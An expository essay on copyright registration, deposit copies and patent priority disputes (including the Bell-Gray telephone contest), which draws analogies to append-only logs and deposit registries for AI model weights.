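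The certificate also came to contain more facts. In 1909 it had to state little more than the title, the claimant's name and address, and the date of deposit. Congress added the author's name in 1947 and, in 1976, details such as the date of creation and any earlier works the author had used. Courts presume all these facts are true, although the applicant supplied them. The 1976 Act limited the presumption to works registered within five years of publication, because Congress thought later claims less reliable. About 98.6% of the registrations made from 1978 to 2012 met this limit, counting works registered before publication.

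The larger awards are a strong reason to register. An owner who registers in time can claim damages set by statute without proving loss, and may recover legal fees. Registration also helped determine which books qualified for Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors.

The fine rose from $1,000 to $2,500 after 1976, but $2,500 in 1978 bought only about 40% of what $1,000 had bought in 1913. Prosecutions are also very rare, and one scholar found only two from 1999 to 2002.

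The civil rules used to be harsher on careless applicants. In 1980 a court invalidated the registration of a stuffed toy gorilla because the company had not told the Office that it had based the toy on an older one with no copyright. At that time, courts asked whether the undisclosed facts might have led the Office to refuse registration. Since 2008 they have had to ask the head of the Office whether the Office would have refused. Under *Unicolors*, an applicant who misunderstands the law has not knowingly made a false statement. This protects honest applicants from losing a good claim on a technicality, as some British publishers did, but it also gives them less reason to take care.

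The presumption can decide a case. The clothing company Samara Brothers won $912,856.77 from Wal-Mart for copyright infringement over children's clothes decorated with strawberries, daisies, hearts and tulips. Wal-Mart argued on appeal that some of the designs were too ordinary for copyright. The majority relied on the registrations and required Wal-Mart to show that Samara had copied the designs from someone else. One judge dissented, saying the court should have asked whether a plain heart was creative at all. Other courts give certificates less weight. A federal appeals court said in 2010 that the presumption was "fairly easy to rebut" because the Office issued registrations after only a cursory look. But a defendant still has to pay for a lawsuit to rebut it, and many will prefer to settle.

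Courts have also disagreed about whether authors must watch the register. A person who claims to own a copyright has three years to sue after learning that somebody else denies it. If registration alone started that period, a thief could register a song, wait three years and keep it. One federal appeals court treated registration as notice to everyone. In *Wilson v. Dynatone* (2018), another held that registration alone does not start the period, because authors would otherwise have to monitor the register constantly, which it called "an intolerable and unrealistic burden".

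Sigstore relies on publishers to monitor new entries, which the *Wilson* court thought unreasonable to expect of authors. Software makes this much easier for publishers, because a program can read every new log entry and alert them when their names appear. An author would have to search for copies of a work under titles and names that a thief had chosen. A model developer would face the same difficulty if somebody registered a slightly altered copy of its weights under another name, because neither the name nor the hash would match.

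### 52,008 cancellations

To find out how often the Office corrects the register, Lauriat and Brauneis obtained the record of every registration it cancelled between 1 January 1978 and 16 June 2021. The 52,008 cancellations amount to roughly one for every 443 of the 23,037,726 registrations the Office issued from 1978 through 2021. The ratio is approximate because some cancelled registrations dated from before 1978.

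The Office had no standard wording for its reasons, so Lauriat and Brauneis sorted the notes into categories themselves:

| Reason for cancellation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fee not paid | 18,523 | 35.6% |
| Registered as published when unpublished | 13,375 | 25.7% |
| Registered as unpublished when published | 11,797 | 22.7% |
| Registered in the wrong class | 3,391 | 6.5% |
| Nothing in the work that copyright could protect | 539 | 1.0% |
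| Wrong claimant | 422 | 0.8% |
| Settlement of a lawsuit | 414 | 0.8% |
| Duplicate registration | 339 | 0.7% |
| Essential information missing or questionable | 260 | 0.5% |
| Deposited copy missing or defective | 251 | 0.5% |
| Wrong author | 52 | 0.1% |
| Court order | 46 | 0.1% |
| Seven smaller categories, such as withdrawal by the applicant | 719 | 1.4% |
| Other | 1,683 | 3.2% |
| No reason given | 196 | 0.4% |

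The first four rows account for 90% of the total and have little to do with false claims. The Office gives published and unpublished works different kinds of registration number and numbers each class of work separately. An applicant who ticks the wrong box therefore needs a new registration, and the Office cancels the old one. The Office promptly re-registered nearly all of these works under corrected numbers.

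Only 474 cancellations concerned a wrong claimant or author, about one for every 48,600 registrations issued. That number would stay low even if the register contained a great many false claims, because outsiders have no procedure for challenging one. The Office doesn't hold hearings between rival claimants or settle disputes about facts. Lauriat and Brauneis think the 474 cases probably came from documents in the Office's own files, such as a deposited copy that named a different owner.

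Nobody knows how many registered claims are false. Lauriat and Brauneis list several registrations that remain in the catalogue after a court rejected the claim. One covers a Kansas telephone directory, although the Supreme Court held in 1991 that its names, towns and telephone numbers had no copyright protection. These examples show that errors survive, but not how often, because Lauriat and Brauneis picked them individually. They recommend that the Copyright Office audit its records, but accept that an audit might find fewer errors than they fear.

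### A fraudulent registration that stayed in the catalogue

*Canadian Standards Association v. P.S. Knight* shows what can happen after a court has found a claim to be false:

1. In September 2020, the US Copyright Office registered the defendants' claim to part one of the Canadian Electrical Code.
2. In 2023, a federal court declared the registration invalid because the defendants had clearly obtained it by fraud. It ordered them to cancel it.
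3. The defendants appealed and won on other grounds. They did not challenge the order to cancel, which remained in force.
4. The registration was still in the online catalogue when Lauriat and Brauneis wrote their 2026 article, with nothing to distinguish it from a valid one.

The court directed its order at the defendants because, under the leading precedent, it could not order the Copyright Office to act. In that precedent, *Brownstein v. Lindsay* (2014), a federal appeals court held that judges may decide who owns a copyright but may not cancel its registration, because no statute gives them that power. Victorian judges could strike out such entries in the register at Stationers' Hall.

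The *Brownstein* court also described the Copyright Office as part of the legislative branch, which would make it harder for judges to give it orders. Lauriat and Brauneis reject this argument because the Office performs an executive function when it registers works. Congress already lets courts cancel registrations of trademarks and boat-hull designs. The Copyright Office administers the boat-hull registrations, and it complied when a court ordered a cancellation. Congress could probably give courts the same power over copyright registrations.

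Until it does, courts have to rely on people with little reason to help. The registrant would rather keep the registration. The winner is already safe from it and would have to pay for further proceedings to enforce the order. The winner may even agree to drop the order in a settlement. Someone else who later receives a threatening letter may never learn that a court rejected the claim. Lauriat and Brauneis could not tell whether registrants were ignoring such orders or the Office was failing to act on their requests.

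To warn the public, Congress has also required courts since 1978 to tell the Copyright Office about copyright lawsuits and judgments, and required the Office to publish the notices. The Office added about 3,000 of them to its catalogue, then stopped in May 1980, probably for lack of money. In 2007 it got permission to destroy notices after three years. The 1980 judgment against the toy gorilla is still in the catalogue as a separate document, but the gorilla's own entry mentions only that the Office has correspondence on file.

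Faster cancellation would carry its own risks. In the 1980s a defendant's lawyer met privately with Office staff about a company called Kiddie Rides. The Office then cancelled six of the company's registrations after examining the deposits for only two. It reinstated them when the company sued, and a judge ordered the government to pay the company's legal costs. The Office now discourages cancellation requests from anyone except the owner. It can still act on information from other sources, and it opened a review of the comic *Zarya of the Dawn* after the registered author posted on social media about the use of AI. Even then, it writes to the registrant and allows thirty days for a reply.

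### The case for accepting unchecked claims

Checking every claim of ownership would make registration slow and expensive, and often the evidence would not show who the owner is. When registration is cheap, people register many more claims. Each claim gives the public a name to contact for permission, and if the claim is false, the real owner can discover it more easily.

The presumption of truth also began because owners before 1909 could lose good cases when the paperwork no longer existed. It was hard to prove, for example, that nobody had published a thirty-year-old painting before its owner claimed copyright. A certificate now serves as proof of such facts unless the other side has contrary evidence. Registration also helps buyers and lenders, because a registered work can have a recorded chain of owners that protects them against competing sales.

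Canada's royal commission on copyright took a less favourable view in 1957. The Canadian register was optional, and its certificates were prima facie evidence of ownership. Benjamin Kaplan's study in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960) summarises the objection that an applicant could obtain a certificate with an unsupported statement, which a defendant then had to disprove. The commission recommended abolishing this presumption of ownership, and thought there was little point in keeping the register without it.

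Lauriat and Brauneis would keep both and improve the correction process. They argue that weakening certificates would be a first step towards abolishing registration, and that the market would lose a useful source of information. Their argument is persuasive for a register that people can correct, but they also show that people largely can't correct the American one. For now, the Canadian objection seems to fit the American register better.

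A model log could avoid much of the harm from false entries if its entries had no special legal status. A false entry could still mislead a customer, but the real developer would not have to disprove it in court. The log would also appeal less to developers, who might want an entry because it would help them in a dispute.

### Corrections in an append-only log

Copyright owners in the United States can correct a mistake in a registration by filing a supplementary registration. The Copyright Office adds it to the record and leaves the original unchanged, much like an append-only log. The two entries are supposed to refer to each other, but a reader who looks only at the original may still rely on the mistake.

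This procedure is open only to the author, the owner or someone acting for them. A rival has to register a competing claim, and the Office refuses to link the two entries. One applicant worked around this by entering the number of an ex-partner's registration in a field meant for something else, with an explanation that the ex-partner had registered the work without permission. Anyone who finds the second entry can trace the first, but the first doesn't mention the second.

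When the Copyright Office cancels a registration, it removes the names of the claimed owner and author from the online catalogue, along with the original date. Readers can then find the entry only by its number or exact title, so they can't check whether a claimant has a history of cancelled registrations. An append-only log would keep the false claim, the claimant's name and the later correction available, and a monitor could detect an operator who tried to remove any of them.

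Logging the first entry would not make it any truer, and the log's proofs could make a false claim look more convincing. A fraudulent entry would still have a valid inclusion proof after someone corrected it. The correction could include the old entry's hash to link the two, but a customer who received only the old entry and its proof would not know about the correction. The customer's software would have to search for later entries about the same model each time, and it would need a verifiable map to be sure that the operator had not left one out.

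The operator would also need a rule about whose corrections count. If anyone could correct an entry, a competitor could file false corrections against a genuine model. If only an entry's original publisher could correct it, an impostor would have no reason to, and the real developer would have to file a competing claim, as American authors do.

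## Copyright deposit and the missing or mismatched copy

A register entry is of little use in a dispute unless people can tell which work it covers. A title is rarely enough, because several songs or models may share one. The US Copyright Office therefore requires a deposit, usually one or two copies of the work. *Deposits* (2021), a chapter of the Office's staff manual, explains that examiners use the copy to check the application, courts may use it as evidence, and the Library of Congress may add it to its collections. These uses can conflict, because the Library wants the best published edition, whereas a court may need the exact version the applicant submitted decades earlier.

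### From local courts to the Library of Congress

Under the first federal copyright law, passed in 1790, an author recorded a book's title with the clerk of the local federal district court and sent a copy of the book to the Secretary of State. From 1831 the clerks collected the copies and forwarded them to Washington once a year. Each court kept its own ledgers. Some of these ledgers and many of the early copies have since disappeared. In 1870 Congress moved both registration and deposit to the Library of Congress, giving it a steady supply of new books.

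Deposit also saved many early films. Until 1912 US copyright law had no category for them, so producers registered them as photographs. Many printed every frame on long rolls of photographic paper and deposited the rolls. The original films were on nitrate stock, which decays and burns easily, and most are lost. The paper lasted, and in the 1950s and 1960s technicians photographed the rolls back onto film, recovering about 3,000 titles. Some producers had deposited only a few frames from each scene, which is enough to identify a film but not to restore it.

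The paper rolls have also corrected film history. The deposited copy of *Life of an American Fireman* (1903) shows a whole rescue from inside a burning house and then the whole rescue again from outside. Historians once credited the film with pioneering the technique of cutting back and forth between two views of the same event, because they were watching a print that somebody had re-edited.

### Copies the Office no longer has

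US law now has two deposit requirements. Anyone who publishes a work in the United States must send the Library of Congress two copies within three months, whether or not they register it. Anyone who registers a work must include a deposit with the application, and the same copies usually satisfy both rules.

Under the U.S. Code, every copyright deposit becomes the property of the U.S. government, and the Library of Congress may take any published work for its collections. The Copyright Office must keep unpublished works for the full term of copyright, which generally ends 70 years after the author's death, unless it has made a complete facsimile. It has much more freedom with published works. In 1983 it decided that it had room to keep them for no more than five years, or for ten or more if possible for visual art, which was more often the subject of lawsuits. Owners can ask the Office to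 store a published deposit for the full term, for a fee.

A deposit may therefore be gone by the time anyone sues. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Litigation Services* page, the Office cannot supply deposits it has not retained. If the Library of Congress took the copy, the litigant has to apply there. Anyone can inspect the deposits the Office still holds by going to Washington, but the Office gives copies only to the registered claimant, the claimant's agent and lawyers in a dispute over the work.

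Mary Lippitt, a consultant on organisational change, sued the company Construx over a chart. IP Update's *Off the Charts* explains that she said she had registered it in 1987 as part of a presentation, but the Copyright Office had since destroyed the deposit as a matter of routine. The trial judge ruled partly for Construx without letting a jury decide whether she had registered the chart. In 2023 an appeals court reversed that ruling because the evidence left the question open. It also threw out a jury verdict and an award of legal fees, according to Justia's summary of *Enterprise Management Limited, Inc. v. Construx Software Builders, Inc* (2023).

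A logged hash would help in a case like this. If the presentation had been a computer file and the Office had recorded its hash, Lippitt could have produced her own copy and shown that it was identical. The Office could then have destroyed its copy without destroying the evidence, as long as somebody had kept the file unchanged.

### Excerpts and blacked-out code

Some works are too large, too valuable or too secret to hand over in full. Under the Copyright Act of 1909, a film producer could register an unpublished film by sending a title, a description and at least two prints from different sections. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, software companies can now register a program by depositing only a selection of its source code, although the Library of Congress's compulsory deposit requires two complete copies of a published program.

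Applicants usually submit the first and last 25 pages. If those pages contain trade secrets, the applicant can black out parts of them, as long as more is visible than hidden and the visible part includes a reasonable amount of original code. The applicant can instead send fewer pages with nothing blacked out.

Suppose a company registers a 10,000-page program this way and later sues a competitor. It produces the whole program in court, and the first and last 25 pages match the deposit. The match is good evidence that the company had those 50 pages when it applied. The match doesn't show what was in the other 9,950 pages, which the company might have rewritten since then to resemble the competitor's program. For those pages, the company would need other evidence, such as dated backups or testimony from its programmers.

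Courts have treated unauthorised gaps in a deposit in different ways. In *Shady Records* (2005), a record company deposited only 36 seconds of a song lasting more than 13 minutes, and the court held that the registration was valid but covered only those 36 seconds. In *Geoscan* (2000), a federal appeals court rejected an infringement claim because the owner had deposited an incomplete copy of its software.

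A Merkle tree would fix the weakness in a blacked-out deposit. The company would hash each of the 10,000 pages, build a tree from the hashes, and give the registry the tree head along with the 50 visible pages and their inclusion proofs. The other pages would stay secret, but the company could no longer change them undetected. If it produced page 6,000 in court, anyone could check that page against the tree head. Each hidden page's hash would need to include a random value, because an outsider could otherwise guess a short or predictable page and test the guess.

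### Songs limited to their sheet music

In December 1967 a music publisher registered "Taurus", an instrumental by Randy Wolfe, the guitarist of the band Spirit. At the time, the Copyright Office did not accept recordings as deposits for compositions, so the publisher wrote out the music and sent in a single page. In 2014 Michael Skidmore, a trustee for Wolfe's estate, sued Led Zeppelin, alleging that the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" copied "Taurus".

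The trial judge would not let the jury compare "Stairway to Heaven" with Spirit's recording of "Taurus", which contained embellishments missing from the one-page deposit copy. Skidmore's guitarist performed the deposited version instead. The jury found that Led Zeppelin's Jimmy Page and Robert Plant had access to "Taurus", but that the songs were not similar enough for infringement. On appeal, in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin*, McKeown, Watford and Ikuta (2020) disagreed about the jury instructions but agreed about the deposit. The court held that the deposit copy set the limits of the copyright.

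The court relied first on the wording of the 1909 Act, which required the owner of an unpublished composition to deposit "one complete copy" of it. It also relied on the purposes of deposit, one of which is to let other musicians know what an owner has claimed. They can't look that up if the owner can add to the claim later. The Copyright Office's 1967 manual told staff to consider warning composers that "protection extends only to the material actually deposited". Skidmore asked what would happen if the Office lost a deposit, and the court declined to answer.

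It is hard to tell how much the ruling affected the verdict. The recording might have made the songs sound more alike to the jury, but Watford thought no reasonable jury could have found infringement even with an additional instruction that Skidmore wanted.

The Second Circuit applied the same rule to Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On" in *Structured Asset Sales, LLC v. Sheeran* (2024). Gaye's co-writer, Ed Townsend, had registered the song in 1973 with five pages of sheet music showing the melody, harmony, rhythm and lyrics but no bass line. Structured Asset Sales, an investment firm that owned a one-ninth share of the royalties, claimed that Ed Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud" copied the song. Its expert argued that any musician reading the chords would play the bass notes E flat, G, A flat and B flat, which match the bass lines in both recordings, but he conceded that this was one of "many possibilities".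 The trial judge excluded his opinion about the bass line. The appeals court upheld that decision, though it accepted that an expert might sometimes help a jury interpret a deposit.

Structured Asset Sales would probably have lost even with the bass line. The appeals court also found that the chord sequence and its rhythm were too common to protect, and that the two songs had different melodies and lyrics. In 2020 the firm registered the sound recording of "Let's Get It On" separately and brought a second lawsuit. That case was on hold in June 2025, according to KSL's *Supreme Court rejects bid to revive copyright suit over Ed Sheeran hit*.

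Both rulings concern music registered under the 1909 Act. Composers have been able to deposit recordings since 1978, so newer songs need not have the same gap between the deposited sheet music and the performance. A similar gap could easily arise for AI models. If a developer logged its full-precision weights but served customers a quantized copy, with hidden instructions and filters that affect the answers, the log entry would correctly identify a file that no customer had used.

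The Taurus rule discourages applicants from leaving things out, because an incomplete deposit limits what they can claim. A developer that logs its model to prove ownership has a similar reason to be thorough, but one that logs it because a regulator requires it may benefit from an incomplete record, since the regulator can't inspect what is missing. A compulsory register would therefore need penalties for omissions, or inspectors who compare the deposited model with the one in use.

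### A song rebuilt from memory

Fernando Torres-Negrón, a songwriter in rural Puerto Rico, wrote "Noche de Fiesta" for a friend's band in 1993. He gave the friend his only copy of the lyrics and a cassette of himself singing. In 2001 he learned that record companies had released the song on three CDs without asking him. To register the song, he typed out the lyrics and recorded himself singing it again while clapping the rhythm. The Copyright Office issued a certificate, and a jury found that J & N Records had infringed his copyright.

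The trial judge overturned the verdict, and an appeals court agreed. Lipez (2007), in *Torres-Negrón v. J & N Records, LLC*, held that the law requires a copy of the original, not a reconstruction from memory. Courts forgive small mistakes in an application, such as a wrong date or a missing co-author, but Lipez thought the Copyright Office would have refused this application if it had known where the tape came from. Torres argued that the rule should apply only when the parties disagree about who wrote a song. Lipez answered that the meaning of "copy" could not change from one lawsuit to the next.

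The rule protects against people who hear a hit, record their own version and claim to have written it years earlier. In *Coles v. Wonder* (2002), a man who said he had written "For Your Love" in 1982 sued Stevie Wonder over a song with the same title. His deposit was a recording from 1990, and he no longer had an earlier one. The court held his registration invalid, but said he could have met the requirement by listening to a 1982 recording, or reading notes from that year, before recording the 1990 version.

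The result was harsh for Torres, who lost on a formality after a jury had believed him. The trial judge had given other grounds for overturning the verdict, including doubts about the damages, so Torres might have lost anyway. In 2010 the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a court has no power to hear a case when the registration is defective. The U.S. Copyright Office still follows the definition of a copy that Lipez adopted, which requires it to be virtually identical to the original and made by referring directly to it.

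Some applicants send the wrong copy. Law Journal Newsletters' *Cameo Clips* (2014) reports on music producers who deposited the defendants' album instead of their own original recordings. An appeals court upheld a ruling against them because they had not shown that the album met the deposit requirements.

A hash logged when a model is released would settle whether a later file is the original, but it would be a stricter test than the copyright rule. If a developer converted the weights to another file format without changing any of the numbers, a court could reasonably call the result virtually identical, but the hash would not match. A developer that lost its weights and repeated the training would be in much the same position as Torres. Unless it had made the training exactly repeatable, as Donaghy and colleagues did with OPEN-1B, the new weights would differ from the logged ones, and the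 developer could not use the log to show that both came from the same recipe.

### Compulsory deposit as a taking of property

Valancourt Books, run from its founder's home in Richmond, Virginia, publishes rare and out-of-print fiction and prints copies only when customers order them. In June 2018 the Copyright Office demanded one copy each of 341 of its books for the Library of Congress. Valancourt replied that it could not afford the cost of more than $2,500 and offered to sell the books to the government at cost. The Office still demanded copies but reduced the list to 240 titles. Refusal could have cost Valancourt up to $250 per book, or $60,000 in total, plus the books' retail price and a further $2,500 if the refusal was wilful or repeated.

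Valancourt sued and won on appeal. *Valancourt Books, LLC v. Garland* (Srinivasan, 2023) held that the demand violated the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Taking someone's books is a clear example unless the owner has agreed to give them up in exchange for a benefit. The government argued that the benefit was copyright itself.

That argument would have worked under earlier laws. In 1790 authors had to deposit a copy to obtain copyright, and from 1909 they could lose it if they ignored a demand for copies. The Copyright Act of 1976 gave authors copyright as soon as they wrote a work down and replaced that penalty with fines. Publishers like Valancourt now receive nothing extra for the books they hand over.

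Srinivasan compared two Supreme Court cases. In *Monsanto* (1984), the government could require a pesticide company to disclose trade secrets because the company received a licence to sell pesticides in return. In *Horne* (2015), the government could not take part of a farmer's raisin crop in exchange for letting him sell the rest, because he was already entitled to sell raisins.

The government also said that Valancourt could have avoided the demand by giving up its copyrights for free. The court found that nobody had told Valancourt about this option before it sued, and that the only published procedure had a $125 fee. The court left open whether a free and well-publicised way to abandon copyright would make the demand lawful.

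The ruling is also narrow in that it concerns physical copies and does not affect the deposits that accompany voluntary registration. During the lawsuit, the Office had offered to accept electronic copies, but Valancourt declined, partly because it had probably lost some of its own files, in part through a burglary. In a letter to Congress, the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) said it disagreed with the decision but would not ask the Supreme Court to review it. The Copyright Office would instead offer electronic deposit and explain in its letters to publishers that they could abandon their copyright. The Department also argued that most demands could continue as before, because they go to publishers who have chosen to buy exclusive rights from authors.

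A US law requiring developers to deposit their weights would face the same constitutional question. Developers would keep their own copies, so they would lose secrecy rather than possession, but *Monsanto* treated trade secrets as property too. Requiring a deposit in return for some special legal protection would probably be constitutional. If the law made deposit a condition of selling the model, the outcome might depend on whether judges saw permission to sell it as a special government benefit, as the Supreme Court did for pesticides but not for raisins.

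### How much of a model to deposit

A model registry could ask for a hash of the model, the whole model, or part of it. A hash is easy to compute and reveals almost nothing about the weights, but nobody can inspect a model from its hash. The jury in *Skidmore* could compare two songs because the Copyright Office had kept the music. If a developer accuses a competitor of fine-tuning its model, comparing hashes won't show whether the competitor did so. A lineage test needs the actual weights or a working copy of the model. Proofs of retention can show that the developer still has the file, but others can examine it only if the developer agrees or a court orders the developer to make it available.

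Depositing the whole model would solve that problem. For models with public weights, this would create few risks, and the registry could preserve the weights if the developer closed or a model-sharing site removed them. For secret models, a registry holding the weights of several leading companies would be an attractive target for thieves, who could steal them all in one break-in.

The Copyright Office lets people inspect deposits without giving them copies, which suggests a partial solution. Investigators could test the model on the registry's computers, which would return only the results. Developers could also encrypt the weights and divide the key among several organisations, so that a thief would have to break into more than one. But the registry would then have to check the file before encryption, because otherwise a developer could encrypt random numbers and deposit those instead.

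A partial deposit exposes less than a full one. The registry could hold a few readable blocks of weights and a Merkle tree head covering all of them, as in the example of the 10,000-page program. Those blocks would be enough to recognise an unchanged copy of the model if one later appeared elsewhere, but they might not identify a quantized or fine-tuned copy. An investigator also could not run the model from a few blocks to compare its answers with those of a company's online service. To link the deposit to the model in use, the company would have to give an inspector access to the complete weights and the servers, or run the service on hardware that attests which file it has loaded.

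## Patent offices, lost records and disputes over who was first

A registry that holds deposits can lose them all at once. On 15 December 1836, fire destroyed Blodget's Hotel in Washington, which housed the US Patent Office. According to the National Archives, staff had stored firewood in the basement near where they dumped hot ashes. The office lost the records of about 10,000 patents, nearly all it had granted since 1790, along with about 7,000 scale models of inventions.

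Many people suspected arson because Congress was investigating the Post Office over dishonest mail contracts and was having trouble getting its records. WETA's *The Patent Office Fire of 1836* (2017) explains that the theory failed because the Post Office rescued its papers, while the Patent Office, which nobody was investigating, lost everything.

### Restoring the lost patents

Five months before the fire, Congress had introduced a system of examination in which the Patent Office compared each application with earlier inventions. The fire left examiners with almost nothing to compare applications with. According to Inventors Digest, the only remaining copies were the handwritten grants, or letters patent, that inventors had kept. The Patent Office asked inventors to send these in for copying. That effort formally ended in 1847, and Smithsonian Magazine's *The Remarkable Effort to Locate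 America’s Lost Patents* puts the number of fully restored patents at about 2,845. For most of the others, only the inventor's name, the date and the title survive, according to Patent Librarian's *U.S. Patents 1790-1836 (X Patents)*.

The government cancelled the patents that nobody restored, according to Justia's *X Patent*. This probably made little difference to the oldest ones, because patents lasted fourteen years and most of those granted before the end of 1822 had already expired. The owner of a newer patent who had lost the letters patent was much worse off.

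An append-only log would have protected these records against forgery but not against fire. If the Patent Office had published a tree head covering all its files in November 1836, inventors could have proved that their copies matched the lost originals, as a logged hash could have done for Lippitt's presentation. Instead, many inventors had to submit a new drawing, and because the office had no original to compare it with, an inventor could have added an improvement without the office noticing.

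The tree head would not have restored any of the lost specifications, though, and an examiner in 1837 could not have compared a new pump with an old one using only a name, a date, a title and a hash. The log would at least have preserved the number of entries. As Bisno explains in *The search for lost X-patents*, the Patent Office filed the early patents by name and date instead of numbering them, and the exact total remains uncertain.

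Protecting records against loss requires more copies. After its first fire, the Patent Office began to require more than one copy of supporting documents, so it did not completely lose any patent when another fire damaged about 80,000 patent models and 600,000 copies of drawings in 1877. Log entries are small enough for any monitor to keep a full set, but AI models are harder to copy.

### Bell and Gray on 14 February 1876

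On 14 February 1876, lawyers for two inventors filed papers about the telephone with the Patent Office. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyers filed a full patent application. Elisha Gray's filed a caveat, a confidential notice that Gray was working on an invention and intended to apply for a patent later. Both documents described using a speaker's voice to vary the electrical resistance of a circuit.

Nobody knows for certain whether Bell's patent application or Gray's caveat arrived first. The office marked Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the 39th, but The Delaware Gazette reports evidence that Gray's came in several hours earlier. Hearing Health Matters' *The Graying of Bell's Telephone Patent* attributes the difference to special treatment for Bell's application while Gray's caveat lay in the in-basket. By Gray's account, Bell's lawyer had asked the clerk to enter the fee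 immediately and take the application straight to the examiner. If so, the numbers show the order in which the clerk handled the papers, which may differ from the order in which they arrived. A log operator could likewise hold back one submission and enter a later one first, and every inclusion proof would still be valid. The person who submitted first would need a signed receipt, issued on arrival, to show what had happened.

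US law at the time gave a patent to the first person to invent something, so the order in which Bell's and Gray's papers arrived mattered less than the story suggests, though it did affect the procedure. On 19 February the examiner, Zenas Wilber, suspended Bell's application for three months so that Gray could file a full application and contest the invention. Ellis Spear, a senior official, lifted the suspension because Bell's paper appeared to have arrived earlier in the day than Gray's. Gray could still have applied, but his lawyer advised against it because Bell had sworn to his application on 20 January. Gray abandoned his caveat, and Bell received his patent on 7 March.

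The surviving sketches don't settle who had the idea first. *Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1981) dates Gray's sketch of his device to 11 February, about two months after he thought of it. Bell made his sketch on 9 March, 24 days after filing his patent application. According to Marquette University, the physicist Benjamin Brown concluded in a 2020 paper, based on new sources and technical analysis, that Bell conceived the telephone first.

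### Wilber's affidavits and the Telephone Cases

Wilber later gave contradictory accounts under oath, and neither is reliable evidence. In an April 1886 affidavit, he swore that he was an alcoholic and owed money to Marcellus Bailey, one of Bell's lawyers. He said he had told Bailey about Gray's confidential caveat, shown Bell the drawing, and taken $100 from Bell. Lawyers for Pan-Electric, which the Bell company was suing, had drafted this affidavit. It contradicted one from October 1885, which Wilber now said he had signed while drunk, at the Bell company's request. Bell denied paying him or seeing the caveat.

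The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in appeals by companies that Bell's company had sued for infringement. According to *United States Reports Volume 126*, which contains the 1888 decision known as the Telephone Cases, the companies accused Bell's lawyers of learning about the caveat from Wilber and inserting the passage on variable resistance into Bell's application between 14 and 19 February. Their main evidence was a draft without that passage, which Bell had given to a friend who was going to seek a British patent.

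The Court rejected the charge. The draft was full of corrections and differed from the application in more than thirty other places, so it was probably an earlier version. Bell had also mentioned the effect of variable resistance in a letter of 4 May 1875. A later theory avoids some of these objections by dating the insertion to just before the filing. On this account, the lawyers added the passage to a fresh copy and attached the signature page Bell had sworn to in January.

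The justices divided four to three over whether another inventor, Daniel Drawbaugh, a mechanic from a Pennsylvania village, had made a telephone before Bell. Bell's lawyer conceded that 49 witnesses had testified that they heard speech through Drawbaugh's instruments before Bell's patent. The majority thought that a man who had invented the telephone would not have kept quiet for almost four years while Bell became famous. It also relied on an 1882 test in which reconstructions of the early instruments performed badly. According to the losing side's petition for a rehearing, listeners understood 7 of 137 phrases through one instrument on the second day and 35 of 175 on the third. The dissenters believed the witnesses and would have declared Bell's patent void.

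A reliable timestamp would have answered some of these questions:

| Question | Would a timestamp have settled it? |
|---|---|
| Which paper arrived first on 14 February? | Yes, if the office had stamped both on arrival |
| Did anyone alter Bell's application after filing? | Yes, if the stamp had covered the full text |
| Did anyone alter it between 20 January and the filing? | Only if Bell had also stamped the full text when he swore to it |
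| Had Bell or his lawyers learned of Gray's idea? | No |
| Did Drawbaugh's instruments carry speech before Bell's? | No |

One of Drawbaugh's witnesses, William Zearing, did have a dated record, an account book entry from 23 November 1873 for a payment to Drawbaugh for relettering some weighing scales. Zearing said that when he collected the scales, Drawbaugh told him through a telephone that they were finished. The entry is good evidence of when Zearing did business with Drawbaugh, but the court had only Zearing's testimony for what he heard.

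### Interferences and witnessed notebooks

Under the old law, the Patent Office or a court used a procedure called an interference to decide who had invented something first. The law presumed that the first person to file was the first inventor, so a later filer had to prove they had invented it earlier (Murray and Helm, 2025, *Fed. Circ. In August*). The telephone led to several interferences. *Letter from U.S. Patent Office, Henry Clark Townsend, Ellis Spear*, a letter to Thomas Edison dated March 1878 and kept with the papers on these contests, mentions Bell, Gray and four other people.

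Two dates counted, conception and reduction to practice. Conception was when an inventor had a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. Reduction to practice was when the inventor made it work or filed an application that fully described it. Suppose Ann conceived an invention in January and built it in September, while Ben conceived it in March and built it in June. Ben finished first, but Ann could still win if she proved she had worked on it diligently from just before Ben's conception until September. She might need evidence for every week of that period.

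Her own testimony would not be enough. Stark (2025), a judge of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, explains in *Global Health Solutions LLC v. Selner* why such testimony needs corroboration. An inventor may be tempted to lie to get a patent, and even honest people "can convince themselves" that they thought of a valuable invention. Judges look at all the evidence and give most weight to documents or objects from the time of the work.

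To help prove who invented something first, companies had researchers record experiments in bound notebooks, date each page, and get a colleague to sign as a witness. Several people initialled a page of Alexander Graham Bell's notebook from 8 March 1876. Logging a hash of each page would give stronger proof of the date, because a friendly colleague might sign a backdated page. But a colleague who watched the experiment can also testify that it worked and who carried it out.

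### First inventor to file

The America Invents Act of 2011 ended the US first-to-invent system for new applications, starting on 16 March 2013 (Hartmann and Stach, 2018, *PTAB Institutes Its First Derivation Proceeding*). Since then, when two people independently invent the same thing, the first to file generally gets the patent. In the Act, Congress said the change would give inventors more certainty and bring US law closer to that of nearly all other countries.

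Interferences could also be very expensive. Drawbaugh's side told the Supreme Court in 1888 that he had not applied for a patent earlier partly because advisers had warned him that the interference that would follow would cost an enormous amount.

A filing-date rule makes most disputes easy to settle, because the office can compare two dates without investigating years of work. But it rewards filing early over inventing first. Under the present law, Bell's letter of 1875 and Gray's earlier thinking would not by themselves give either man priority. Drawbaugh, who said he had applied in July 1880, would have been too late to get the patent. His witnesses might still have caused a long trial, because public use of an invention before the filing date can defeat someone else's patent.

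Renner Otto's *The Federal Circuit Issues Its First Opinion in an AIA Derivation Case* describes two exceptions the law makes for an inventor who files second. One applies if the inventor made the invention public before the other person filed, and no more than a year before the inventor's own filing. The other applies if the first filer took the idea from the inventor, which lawyers call derivation.

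### Three hours between two emails

Few inventors have tried to prove derivation at the Patent Office. Lovsin (2018) counted 14 petitions in the first five years, compared with thousands for the Act's other new procedures. The office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board opened its first derivation trial in March 2018, over a window component, and found no derivation. According to the law firm Finnegan, the total had reached 18 petitions by the time of that decision. Law360's *GLOBAL HEALTH SOLUTIONS LLC Derivation Proceeding* dates the Board's second decision to March 2023.

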